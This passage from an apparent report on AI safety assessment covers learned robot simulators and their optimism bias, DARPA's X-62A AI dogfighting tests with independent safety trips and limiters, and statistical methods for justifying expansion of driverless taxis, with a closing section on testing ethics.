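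### RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989

By 2026, learned simulators had produced much higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared results from its simulator with RoboArena, a public ranking of policies based on real trials at many sites. Each simulation started from the first images of a real RoboArena trial and ran the policy for 30 seconds. Another AI model, GPT-4o, then scored the video. Across 4,186 simulated trials of eight policies, the correlation with the real ranking was 0.989. The comparison took 100 hours on one advanced graphics processor.

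Automatic scoring removes one limit of DeepMind's test, which required people to watch every video. But an automatic judge has to distinguish the policy's mistakes from the simulator's. If a cup vanishes just before the robot puts it down, a pass-or-fail score counts this as the policy's failure. RoboWorld's judge checks for such faults in the wrist camera's view, where they are most common, and uses the other views to score progress from 0 to 5. Replacing this score with pass or fail lowered the rank correlation from 0.970 to 0.922.

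An automatic judge can also make mistakes. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, reviewed about 150 ways of scoring robots and found that the cheaper and faster a score is to obtain, the less it reveals about whether the robot did the task. They write that a judge scoring a generated video has to decide whether the real attempt would have ended the same way. Ma and colleagues had three annotators answer that question for each episode in a large simulated collection. The best simulators for this purpose stayed faithful to the robot's actions over long episodes, but did not necessarily produce the most realistic images.

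RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989 is impressive, but it comes from only eight policies. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.94 to 0.998. Each policy's score was also an average of about 500 simulated trials, so errors in opposite directions could easily cancel out.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to place the robot in extreme settings, such as a spacecraft and a nuclear facility. The scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena ranking, which the researchers present as a sign that the simulator could test policies before anyone sends a robot to such places. But the ranking comes from ordinary rooms, and nobody ran the policies in a real spacecraft. The correlation would be just as high if the edited background had no effect on the simulation, so it doesn't show that the predictions are right for those settings.

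### Ranking a policy that nobody has tested

A correlation describes old policies, but developers mostly want to evaluate new ones. A new policy may approach objects from a different angle or grip them differently. The simulator then has to predict the results of movements that are rare or missing in its training data, and it may misrank the policy. In their survey of video models, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) likewise do not assume that a model that does well on individual video tasks has learned how the world works in general.

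A comparison in *PrimeSim* (2026) shows how a ranking can go wrong at the top even when the correlation is high. It tested eight policies with success rates from 29.3% to 85.0% in two world models. The reference was a conventional simulator called LIBERO, so the results do not show how either world model would compare with a real robot. PrimeSim's own model put all eight in the right order and was off by 2.8 points on average. The other model had a correlation of 0.91, but it underestimated the best policies the most:

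| Success rate in LIBERO | Underestimate | Success rate in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 12.0 points | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 12.7 points | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 18.3 points | 66.7% |

A developer who relied on this model would have ranked the best of the three policies last. A new policy is usually meant to beat the existing ones, so its performance is likely to fall in the range where this model was least accurate.

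### Training data with too few failures

DeepMind's video model made tasks look harder than they were, but other world models make them look easier, which is more dangerous. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), policies did better in both world models tested than on the real robot, although the comparison used only five real trials for each policy and task.

*DreamTrue* (2026) measured this error against a conventional simulator. For its baseline world model, the relationship between the real rate *x* (here, the rate in the conventional simulator) and the predicted rate *y* was

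*y* = 0.919*x* + 0.087

A policy that never succeeded would get a predicted success rate of 8.7%, while the prediction for one that always succeeded would be almost exact. The baseline model often turned failed grasps into completed tasks. DreamTrue's improved model removed most of this bias and reduced the average error from 12.9 points to 7.1.

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call the problem optimism bias and define it as the share of actions that fail in reality but succeed in the generated video. They tested it by altering successful movements so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip or opening the gripper too early. The bias was widespread among the 12 model configurations they examined. Its exact size is less certain, because the paper gives two figures for one model in a pilot study, 35.7% in a table and 62.1% in the text.

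They attribute this to robot datasets consisting mostly of successful demonstrations. If nearly every recording that starts with a gripper above a cup ends with the cup in the air, a model can predict most of them correctly without relying much on the gripper's movements. It then generates a lifted cup even when the gripper never closes.

Training world models on failures reduces their bias toward predicting success. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful movements, ran them to see which ones failed, and trained existing world models on the results. They then tested the effect on 30 failed attempts by a real arm to pick up a cup. After further training on successful demonstrations alone, the model's prediction was closer to a successful outcome in 27 of the 30 attempts. When the training included failures, that number fell to 10 for one retrained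 model and 12 for another. However, in the main simulated test, the share of successful attempts that the model wrongly predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%.

Running every altered movement takes time. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, skip this step and instead reward their model for videos that follow the altered movement and look physically plausible. However, a plausible failure may not be the one that would have happened. For example, a cup that slips and lands upright looks as believable as one that shatters.

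### Why agreement on averages says little about rare dangers

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulators that predict success rates also predict failures correctly. The researchers ran the same policies in seven world models and a conventional simulator, then compared how, when and under what conditions the policies failed. The best world model's results correlated with the conventional simulator's at 0.597 for success rates, but at only 0.052 for the stage of the task at which each policy failed. When the researchers ran the conventional simulator twice, the corresponding correlations between the two runs were 0.942 and 0.903, so chance explains little of the difference.

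The researchers also looked for small changes to a scene that made a policy much less reliable. In one case, a robot succeeded every time with a bottle turned to −60 degrees and failed every time at −80. Four of the seven world models predicted that the robot would do better at −80 degrees, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes and all seven models, 95.2% of the predictions understated the change. Safety tests have to find these small changes because they can make a reliable policy dangerous.

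The correlations in this section therefore measure several different things:

| Simulator | Compared with | What the correlation covers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Veo model | Real robot | One policy, four kinds of changed scene | 0.86 |
| RoboWorld | Real robots | Average scores of eight policies | 0.989 |
| PrimeSim | Conventional simulator | Average success of eight policies | 0.99 |
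| Best model in WorldFailBench | Conventional simulator | Success of five policies, task by task | 0.597 |
| SureSim, tomato policy | Real robot | Scores on individual objects | 0.72 |
| SureSim, π₀ without the hard position | Real robot | Scores on individual trials | about −0.05 |

The highest values come from averages over many trials of policies that differ widely in ability. Predicting a rare accident is much harder because it means predicting the outcome of a single trial.

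Even a simulator whose success rates correlate perfectly with real ones can rank the more dangerous policy first. Suppose policy A succeeds in 80% of trials but hits someone's hand once in 1,000, while policy B succeeds in 70% and never touches anyone. A simulator that reproduces both success rates exactly but never generates a hand collision will rank A first. Adding the missing collisions would change A's success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the average error of the best simulators here.

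It takes a large number of real trials to reveal such an accident. By the formula for a clean record (3/*n*), it takes about 3,000 trials without a collision to show that a policy hits a hand less than once in 1,000 trials. At OpenVLA's rate of 25 trials per hour of human work, those trials would take 120 hours for one policy in one kind of scene, with a dummy hand. Showing that the policy hits a hand less than once in a million trials would take 120,000 hours.

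SureSim doesn't remove this problem. If neither the robot nor the simulator hits a hand in 60 paired trials, the rectifier is zero and the estimate is the simulator's figure. But by the same formula, the real and simulated outcomes could still differ in up to 5% of cases, and even a million more simulated trials would not lower that limit.

A search like DeepMind's is better suited to rare dangers because it places the hand next to the block in the first image. Any simulated failure that the real robot repeats is a proven fault, however closely the simulator's results correlate with real ones. The search is less reliable for scenes that the robot passes, because a world model with optimism bias may show the gripper stopping just short of the hand when the real one would hit it. Testers could measure this error by rebuilding a random sample of the passed scenes with props and counting how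 often the real robot does harm. If it did none in 60 scenes, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 20 of the passed scenes had been passed wrongly.

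## The X-62A: a learned pilot moves from simulator to fighter aircraft

One mistake in a fighter aircraft can kill the crew. The American military research agency DARPA therefore moved AI agents from simulated to real flight in steps in its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which began in 2019. The agents are programs that learn to fly by reinforcement learning. By September 2023 they were flying the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. In a dogfight, two aircraft manoeuvre at close range for a chance to shoot. The weapons were simulated.

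### Five wins in a simulator

ACE grew out of a simulated competition held in 2019 and 2020, which DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University (APL) built the simulator and a set of practice opponents for eight competing teams. The opponents ranged from one that flew straight and level to one that learned by fighting earlier versions of itself. Each time that most advanced opponent won often enough, a copy of it joined the pool of opponents. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), the programme started with dogfights because human pilots must also master these basic manoeuvres before attempting more complicated missions.

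In the final, an agent from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset that gave him much the same information that the agent had. The agent usually won with a very accurate burst of gunfire as the two aircraft first met.

This was weak evidence about real flying. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had perfect information about both aircraft, which no real sensor provides. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the winning agent had not learned the rules that keep pilots safe in training. The early simulations also had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Reinforcement learning discourages a danger only if the simulation penalises it, so an agent could learn to win with manoeuvres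 that would break a real aircraft or risk a collision.

### From simulated opponents to a real one

The programme then added difficulty in the following order. The last column draws on officials' general descriptions, which include no numerical pass marks.

| Step | What it added | What the agents had to show |
|---|---|---|
| One-on-one simulation, 2019–2020 | Scripted opponents, rival agents, then a human pilot | They could learn basic fighter manoeuvres |
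| Wider simulation, from 2021 | Two aircraft against one, missiles, structural limits and safety rules | They flew safely as a matter of routine |
| Small uncrewed aircraft | DARPA skipped this step | – |
| X-62A against simulated opponents, December 2022 | A real jet, real airspace and safety pilots | They could control the jet and stay inside the airspace |
| X-62A defending against a crewed F-16, September 2023 | A second real aircraft | They flew safely near another aircraft |
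| X-62A attacking a crewed F-16, September 2023 | Nose-to-nose passes, as close as 2,000 feet | They could fight while obeying the safety rules |

In 2021 the plan was to fly the agents on small uncrewed aircraft and then on an L-39 jet trainer, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which put some of the algorithms on its own small aircraft. DARPA dropped the small-aircraft phase when the X-62A became available, and said this saved a year or more (*ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, DARPA, 2023). A small drone has nobody on board to be hurt in a crash, but it handles differently from an F-16, so its flights would have shown less about how the agents would fly one. Without that phase, the programme relied on the X-62A's safety systems and crew to prevent a crash during its first flights in a full-size jet.

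The first of those flights took place between 1 and 16 December 2022. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 flights, split between ACE and its own longer-range combat programme. Agents flew the jet for more than 17 hours in total, according to ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air* (2023). Their opponents existed only in software, so the agents could make mistakes in a dogfight without hitting anyone, as the car on the Michigan test track could.

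DARPA reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Shield AI, one of the four developers whose agents flew for ACE, gives an example in *Autonomy for the World*. Its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. The pilots suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target, and engineers added that limit to the training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no measurements.

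The dogfights against a crewed F-16 began with the AI defending. This order makes sense because the attacking human controlled the approach and could break off if the aircraft got too close. In later engagements the AI attacked, so it controlled the approach, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). If that was their closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, leaving almost no time to act for a safety pilot who waited for a clear sign of danger.

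ACE made 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, according to a Department of Defense update that DefenseScoop (2024) reported. That total includes the dogfights, although *Air & Space Forces Magazine* counts 21 flights before they began. Over those flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Officials told Defense One (*An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, 2024) that engineers could load changes while the jet waited to take off and that the crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air. The officials would not say who won the dogfights.

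### Old safety software around new agents

Changing the software so quickly would normally be reckless in an aircraft with people aboard. It was tolerable because the main safety system was separate from the agents and did not change with them.

The X-62A's safety system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, a safety pilot on the ACE flights, said that things still look as if they are going wrong for a moment after a trip, then slowly improve. The X-62A received new computers in 2022 to run learned models, but the core of the safety system stayed the same. An AFRL official called the trips key to testing quickly, because the team could fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours.

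The crew could also disengage the AI at any time, and they limited how long it was in control. In a separate series of about six flights, agents tried to evade simulated missiles. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent on a tablet and started the test. They took over again once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit, Aerospace America reports. Before these flights, test-pilot students sat in the cockpit during simulations and watched the agents perform the planned manoeuvres.

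Human pilots in practice dogfights follow training rules meant to prevent collisions and other accidents. APL built such rules into the software that connects the agents to the jet, and monitored compliance before the flights (Johns Hopkins APL). During training, a rule such as Shield AI's limit on closing speed changes what the agent learns. Separate software can also check the agent's behaviour in flight, even if the training failed.

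Automatic collision avoidance is a precedent for letting software overrule a pilot. ACAS X only advises pilots, but the F-16's ground collision avoidance system takes control. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's Test Pilot School, named this system among those the AI work builds on. The X-62A had earlier helped develop a version that also avoids other aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*.

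### A limiter that shares control

A safety trip ends the test, which is a drawback when the purpose is to study flight close to the limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler kind of protection on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with a safe one, and changes the mixture as the aircraft nears a limit. It works in three steps, which it repeats throughout the flight:

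1. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now. For most limits, this is a level turn through 180 degrees.
2. It finds *h*, the smallest safety margin during that predicted manoeuvre. If *h* is zero, the aircraft can only just stay within its limits by starting the manoeuvre immediately.
3. It sends the aircraft the command (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command, where *λ* = e^(−*βh*). The constant *β* sets how early the software steps in. If *h* falls below zero, *λ* stays at 1.

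In an example with invented numbers, a pilot climbing towards an altitude limit pulls up at 3 g, while the backup manoeuvre would ease the nose down at 0.5 g. With *β* = 1 and a margin of 5, *λ* is less than 0.01 and the aircraft receives a command of almost exactly 3 g. At a margin of 0.7, *λ* is about 0.5 and the command is 1.75 g. At a margin of zero, the aircraft receives only the backup command.

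A human pilot flew all 14 tests over five flights and tried to break the limits. In one test, he tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between them.

In a test of g-forces, Guardrails capped commands to keep the aircraft between 0.2 and 4 g. In the model behind the software, a capped command can never produce a force outside that range, but the real aircraft exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the delay between a command and the aircraft's response, and count the test as a success. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, so its guarantee does not fully cover the real jet. Engineers who use such a limiter need to set the limit some way below the force that would do harm.

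The flights also did not show how Guardrails would work with an AI at the controls. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a related limiter with a neural network, but only in simulation, where the network flew a detailed model of the X-62A towards another aircraft.

### What a clean record leaves open

According to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. Valpiani defined trust in the programme as whether an agent achieves the aims of a dogfight while complying with those norms. The safety claim would be more useful with a list of the norms, the number of engagements and the closest the agents came to violating each norm.

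Kohler adds that the test pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The automatic system can trip without anyone pressing a switch, so that fact does not show how often it intervened. A count of trips for each version of each agent would be better evidence of how the agents behaved near the limits.

Even if none of the 21 flights needed a takeover, the true rate could be as high as one flight in seven, according to the formula for a clean record (3/*n*). The constant software changes make that limit less reliable.

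The opponent was also safer than an enemy would be, because the F-16's pilot was a colleague who followed training rules and wanted everyone to land safely. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists non-cooperative adversaries among the things the X-62A tests left out, along with real sensors, contested environments and missions other than air-to-air combat.

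The programme therefore supports the claim that a learned controller can be tested in a fighter at close range if it has independent protections. The safety trips depend on a pilot to take over, so an uncrewed aircraft with the same controller would need another way to recover, and that system would need its own evidence. Human supervision can also fail. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver was at the wheel. The X-62A's crew had the advantage of short, planned tests and a system that could react before they did.

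Approval for routine use is another obstacle. In 2024 Valpiani said that no process existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

### Real sensors and standard F-16s

In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A while agents manoeuvred it against a simulated threat. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*.

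Tests in April 2026 began to address the lack of real sensors. An agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The sensor has to find and track the target, so errors in its data can now affect how the agent flies. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes both these tests and a parallel series, which tested another company's agent and stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. The X-62A is also due to receive a new radar and more computing power.

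The Air Force has begun to fly AI agents on standard F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that one was flying under AI control at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. These aircraft will be used in ACE's successor, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which aims to test several aircraft fighting together beyond visual range. Such tests involve more aircraft to keep apart and less certain information about the enemy, but the F-16s still carry pilots, who can switch the AI off.

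## From one city to the next: what safe miles prove about the next stage

Pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI at each new stage of its tests. Driverless taxis have no such crew when they move to a new city. Suppose a company's taxis have driven 69 million miles in city A without killing anyone, and it wants to open in city B. Counting those miles in full assumes that B is no more dangerous for the car than A, but ignoring them discards most of what anyone knows about the car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much the old miles should count. The same calculation applies when a company installs new software in city A.

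### Starting from what engineers already believe

The formula for a clean record (3/*n*) uses only the test miles. Bayesian inference also uses what engineers believed before the test and gives the probability that the car's death rate is below a chosen limit.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate. Engineers can rarely justify a prior in that much detail, yet the result depends heavily on it when the test miles contain few deaths or none. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few statements about the death rate that engineers can defend. It considers every prior consistent with those statements and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car's safety.

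In the paper's main example, a company aims for a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Before road testing, its engineers are 90% confident that they have reached this goal, perhaps because a simple, thoroughly verified backup system can stop the car if the learned software fails. They want to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

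The least favourable distribution has two possibilities. There is a 90% chance that the car only just meets its goal, and a 10% chance that its death rate is just above the human rate. An even worse car would be easier to detect. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is safe are

(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(*n* × (*h* − *g*))

where *h* is the human death rate and *g* is the goal. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so

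*n* = ln(19/9) / (*h* − *g*) ≈ 69 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's method requires 275 million miles, but its 95% means something different. A car worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. With only 10% prior confidence that the car meets the goal, the conservative method requires 476 million miles. Strong prior evidence can therefore replace a great deal of driving, but the company has to produce that evidence.

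To show that its death rate is below 0.412 per 100 million miles, the company in this example needs about 186 million test miles without a death, or 3.9 billion with one. The requirement rises because, after a death, the least favourable case includes a car so safe that it would almost never kill anyone, and the death is strong evidence that the company does not have that car.

### Why city B can need more miles than city A

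For city B, the calculation has another input: how confident the assessor is that the car's death rate there is no higher than in A. If that confidence is 80%, the least favourable distribution has three possibilities:

- a 70% chance that the car just meets its goal in both cities
- a 10% chance that it is slightly worse than human drivers in both
- a 20% chance that it is almost perfect in A but slightly worse than human drivers in B.

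Safe miles in A make it less likely that the car is bad in both cities. Only miles in B can help rule out a car that is excellent in A and bad in B, because such a car would have the same clean record in A.

The table shows how many miles the company needs to drive in B without a death. Zhao and colleagues give the results for 69 million miles in A, and the other rows follow from their formula.

| Miles in A without a death | Certain that B is no worse | 99% confident | 80% confident |
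|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 million | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 0 | 19 million | 177 million |
| 275 million | 0 | 0 | 162 million |
| 10 billion | 0 | 0 | 258 million |

The figure of 177 million miles, which the paper rounds to 170 million, seems paradoxical. The car has already driven 69 million safe miles in A, and the assessor thinks B is probably no worse, yet the car needs more than twice as many miles in B as it did in A. The assessor might do better to ignore the evidence from A and start again.

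The top row shows that the miles in A did help, since B would have needed 194 million without them. The difference comes from the prior evidence. The engineers were 90% confident of meeting their goal in A, but have claimed only that B is probably no worse than A. Zhao and colleagues add that discarding knowledge may be unwise, though comparing the results with and without it can be informative. An assessor with separate grounds for 90% confidence in B could start afresh and need only 69 million miles, but would have to justify that confidence for B's own streets.

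Knowing how B compares with A matters more than adding miles in A. Raising confidence from 80% to 99% that B is no worse than A reduces the driving needed in B by 158 million miles, whereas quadrupling the miles in A reduces it by 15 million. The company would do better to study B's weather, junctions and traffic than to keep driving in A.

Eventually, more safe miles in A increase the number needed in B. A car that just met its goal would cause about one death in 10 billion miles, so driving that far without a death starts to favour the possibility that the car is almost perfect in A and bad in B. Zhao and colleagues call this effect "too good to be true". It arises because the method assumes the worst case, and an assessor who could rule out such a large difference between the cities would avoid it.

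*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) assigns a separate prior confidence to the new conditions. Its example is a car that has driven through autumn and winter and continues into spring and summer in the same city. Dangerous situations make up 9% of driving in the warmer months, compared with 14% in the colder ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that the change does no harm. Yet 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the colder months replace only about 120 in the warmer ones, and the benefit levels off as the number grows. The paper omits the proof, so these figures are provisional. The example also involves a move to easier conditions, so a company going from summer into winter could not claim the same confidence.

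The company has to justify its confidence that a software update is no worse than the version it replaces. It might point to a falling rate of disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues consider that trend useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. One bad update can reverse the trend, and a forecast based on past versions will not show the reversal until failures occur. Safety drivers may also intervene less because they have come to trust the car, which would lower the rate without making the car safer.

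### How many failures the next stage could bring

A simpler limit needs no prior confidence. After *n* miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the next stage is *k* times as long, it covers *kn* miles. The number of failures to expect at that limit is

*kn* × 3/*n* = 3*k*

The original mileage cancels out, so the result is the same after a thousand miles or a billion. A failure can be a death, an injury or any other event the company counts. The table assumes the cars have driven one million miles without a failure.

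| Next stage | *k* | Expected failures at the limit | Chance of at least one at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1 million miles | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million miles | 10 | 30 | Almost 100% |

The true failure rate may be far lower than these figures imply, but the clean record does not rule them out. A company that expands tenfold is therefore relying on other evidence that the car is safe.

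Expanding in small steps is slow. If each stage adds 10% to the total mileage, it takes 59 stages to get from 1 million to 275 million miles. Doubling the total at each stage takes nine stages, but any one of them could bring three failures.

The limit assumes that the failure rate is constant, that one mile does not affect the next, and that the new stage resembles the old. Developers usually break the last assumption on purpose when they add a district, a season or faster roads. If the car fails five times as often per mile in the new district, the limit becomes 15*k*, and even a stage with *k* = 0.1 could bring 1.5 failures.

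### Bootstrapping confidence

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes how some prior confidence in the car can justify a short period of operation. If nothing goes wrong, confidence rises and justifies a longer period. The paper calculates a "confidence horizon" instead of trying to prove a very low accident rate in advance. This horizon is the amount of further operation for which the chance of a mishap stays below a chosen level, such as 5%.

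Suppose engineers are 82% confident that their car is so safe that it will practically never have a mishap. The remaining 18% is the chance that it has a flaw of unknown severity. A serious flaw would probably have shown up already, and a very slight one is unlikely to cause a mishap soon. The worst case is a flaw of intermediate severity, which would have given the car about a 48% chance of completing the miles so far without a mishap. In that case, the clean record cuts the probability of a flaw from 18% to about 9.5%. Over the same distance again, a flawed car has a 52% chance of a mishap, so the overall chance of a mishap is 9.5% × 52%, or about 5%. The company can therefore double its total mileage at a risk of no more than 5%.

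The next table shows how the horizon depends on prior confidence. The first two columns come from the 2021 preprint of *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety*, and the third applies the 3*k* limit to a stage of the same length.

| Prior confidence that the car is practically free of mishaps | Longest next stage with a risk of 5% or less | Chance of a mishap at the 3*k* limit, with no prior confidence |
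|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 times the miles so far | 11% |
| 50% | 0.2 times | 45% |
| 82% | 1 times | 95% |
| 92% | 5 times | Almost 100% |

The horizon is a distance, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner. If 100 cars have run for a year without a mishap and prior confidence is 82%, the same fleet can run for another year before reaching the horizon. A fleet of 200 would reach it in six months, and a fleet of 1,000 in about five weeks. A company can control the risk by slowing the growth of its fleet.

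The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on prior confidence in learned software. Engineers can check conventional software against its requirements, but those methods do not work well for neural networks. According to Bishop and colleagues, adding a separate safety monitor does not solve the problem, because the monitor's effectiveness depends on which mistakes the particular car makes. Bootstrapping suits a lorry in an open-face mine or a driverless metro train better than a car sold to millions of people, because simpler surroundings make it easier to defend both the prior confidence and the assumption that conditions will stay the same.

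Prior confidence can also be badly mistaken. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose safety assessments were wrong. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) showed how even modest doubt about an assessment can account for most of the risk. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner types have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but 10% have one in 100 flights. A passenger on a new type then faces about a one in 1,000 risk of an accident per flight, almost all of it from the possibility that the assessment was wrong. Safe operation under close monitoring gradually lowers that figure.

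Poor records are another weakness. A car's safety monitor can fail by missing a danger or by braking when there is none, but a log may record only that it failed, not how. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that such logs can lead assessors to dangerously overestimate the software's reliability, even when they try to interpret the logs cautiously.

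### Releasing a car before the proof is complete

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) starts from the problem that a company has to decide whether to release a car when it has not yet driven enough miles to prove it safe.

Suppose a company drives 10 million test miles without incident and simulates 10 billion more, using recordings of 100 million miles of driving. If there are 100 kinds of dangerous event, and each happens on average once in 100 million miles, about 37 kinds will be missing from the recordings. Together, the missing kinds will occur about once every 2.7 million miles, and nobody will know how the car handles them.

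Koopman and Wagner propose an approach called Positive Trust Balance, under which a company may release a self-driving car if the evidence supports a reasonable expectation of acceptable safety, even though a worse outcome remains possible. The company must first test as much as is feasible and follow established engineering standards. Because the approach accepts less certainty at release, it sets stricter obligations afterwards. The company has to monitor the car closely and fix problems, which takes a safety culture that responds to bad news.

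Much of the case for expanding to another city depends on near misses, which are more common than crashes. If a car has 1,000 near misses for every injury, a rise in near misses will be visible long before the injuries accumulate. Near misses can only give this warning if they have similar causes to injuries, which the company has to check. Koopman and Wagner rule out waiting for several fatal crashes before acting. They also reject setting low standards at release on the grounds that later updates will fix the faults.

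*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to official approval. A certificate would list permitted combinations of use and context, and regulators would revise the list as evidence came in. In the paper's example, a delivery drone that loses its wireless connection must land on the spot, possibly on top of a delivery robot. The connection rarely fails in a suburb, but concrete buildings make failures more likely in a city. Regulators might therefore approve the same drone for the suburb only, or for the city on condition that it lands on roofs.

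Testing would begin in the laboratory and continue in real surroundings under close control, where testers deliberately look for difficult situations. Ordinary customers would then use the system while it was monitored. A system could also go back a stage if the evidence required it. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this with drug approval in the United States, where a drug may first reach a limited group of patients under careful oversight. Looking for difficult situations corrects a weakness of mileage targets, which a company can meet by driving on easy roads.

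### People who never agreed to the test

Unlike a patient in a drug trial, a pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless taxi has not agreed to take part in an experiment. *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, an ethics case study from Oxford University Press, describes autonomous cars as an experiment that few people have consented to join.

Millar and Hepner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, propose three minimum requirements drawn from medical ethics, though they do not call for randomized trials. Companies should tell people that they are subjects of an experiment that exposes them to harm. They should also keep existing safeguards in place during the test, and report harmful events well enough for the public to scrutinize the test and for somebody to stop it if necessary.

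One reply is that delay also causes deaths. Koopman and Wagner note that a prime reason to introduce driverless cars quickly is to reduce the harm that human drivers cause. Pedestrians did not consent to the risk from human drivers either, and a driverless car does not add to that risk if it is expected to be no more dangerous than the driver it replaces.

This is a good reply only if the expected risk includes the chance that the company is wrong. Suppose a car has a 90% chance of being ten times safer than a human driver and a 10% chance of being 20 times more dangerous. Its expected risk, relative to a human driver's, is

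0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.09

The car is very probably safer, but on average it exposes people to about twice the risk. A small first stage limits the total harm. Over one million miles, the expected number of deaths would be about 0.02, compared with 0.01 for human drivers. A company could defend that extra risk as necessary to find out whether the car is safe, but the people near its cars would bear part of it.

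*Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should share some of their test data with the public through a trusted organization, as a form of compensation and control. Sharing data would let people outside the company check whether the expectation of safety was justified, and give a city better grounds for objecting to the next stage. It is not the same as obtaining consent, but asking every pedestrian would be impossible.

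### How companies decide to move on

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each at a different company, across six countries. None described a universal threshold for moving to the next stage.

Some companies set requirements before a series of tests and compare the results with them. Others measure how many of their planned scenarios they have covered. One participant described releasing in phases, each with a mileage target. Two looked for the point where the company had enough driving data and the car kept behaving as expected as the miles accumulated.

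Two participants said they relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear whether testing had been sufficient, and two said that time and resources influenced how much testing took place. One participant treated certification tests as a minimum and human driving statistics as a higher standard. A company can still adopt its own fixed criteria, as Waymo has done.

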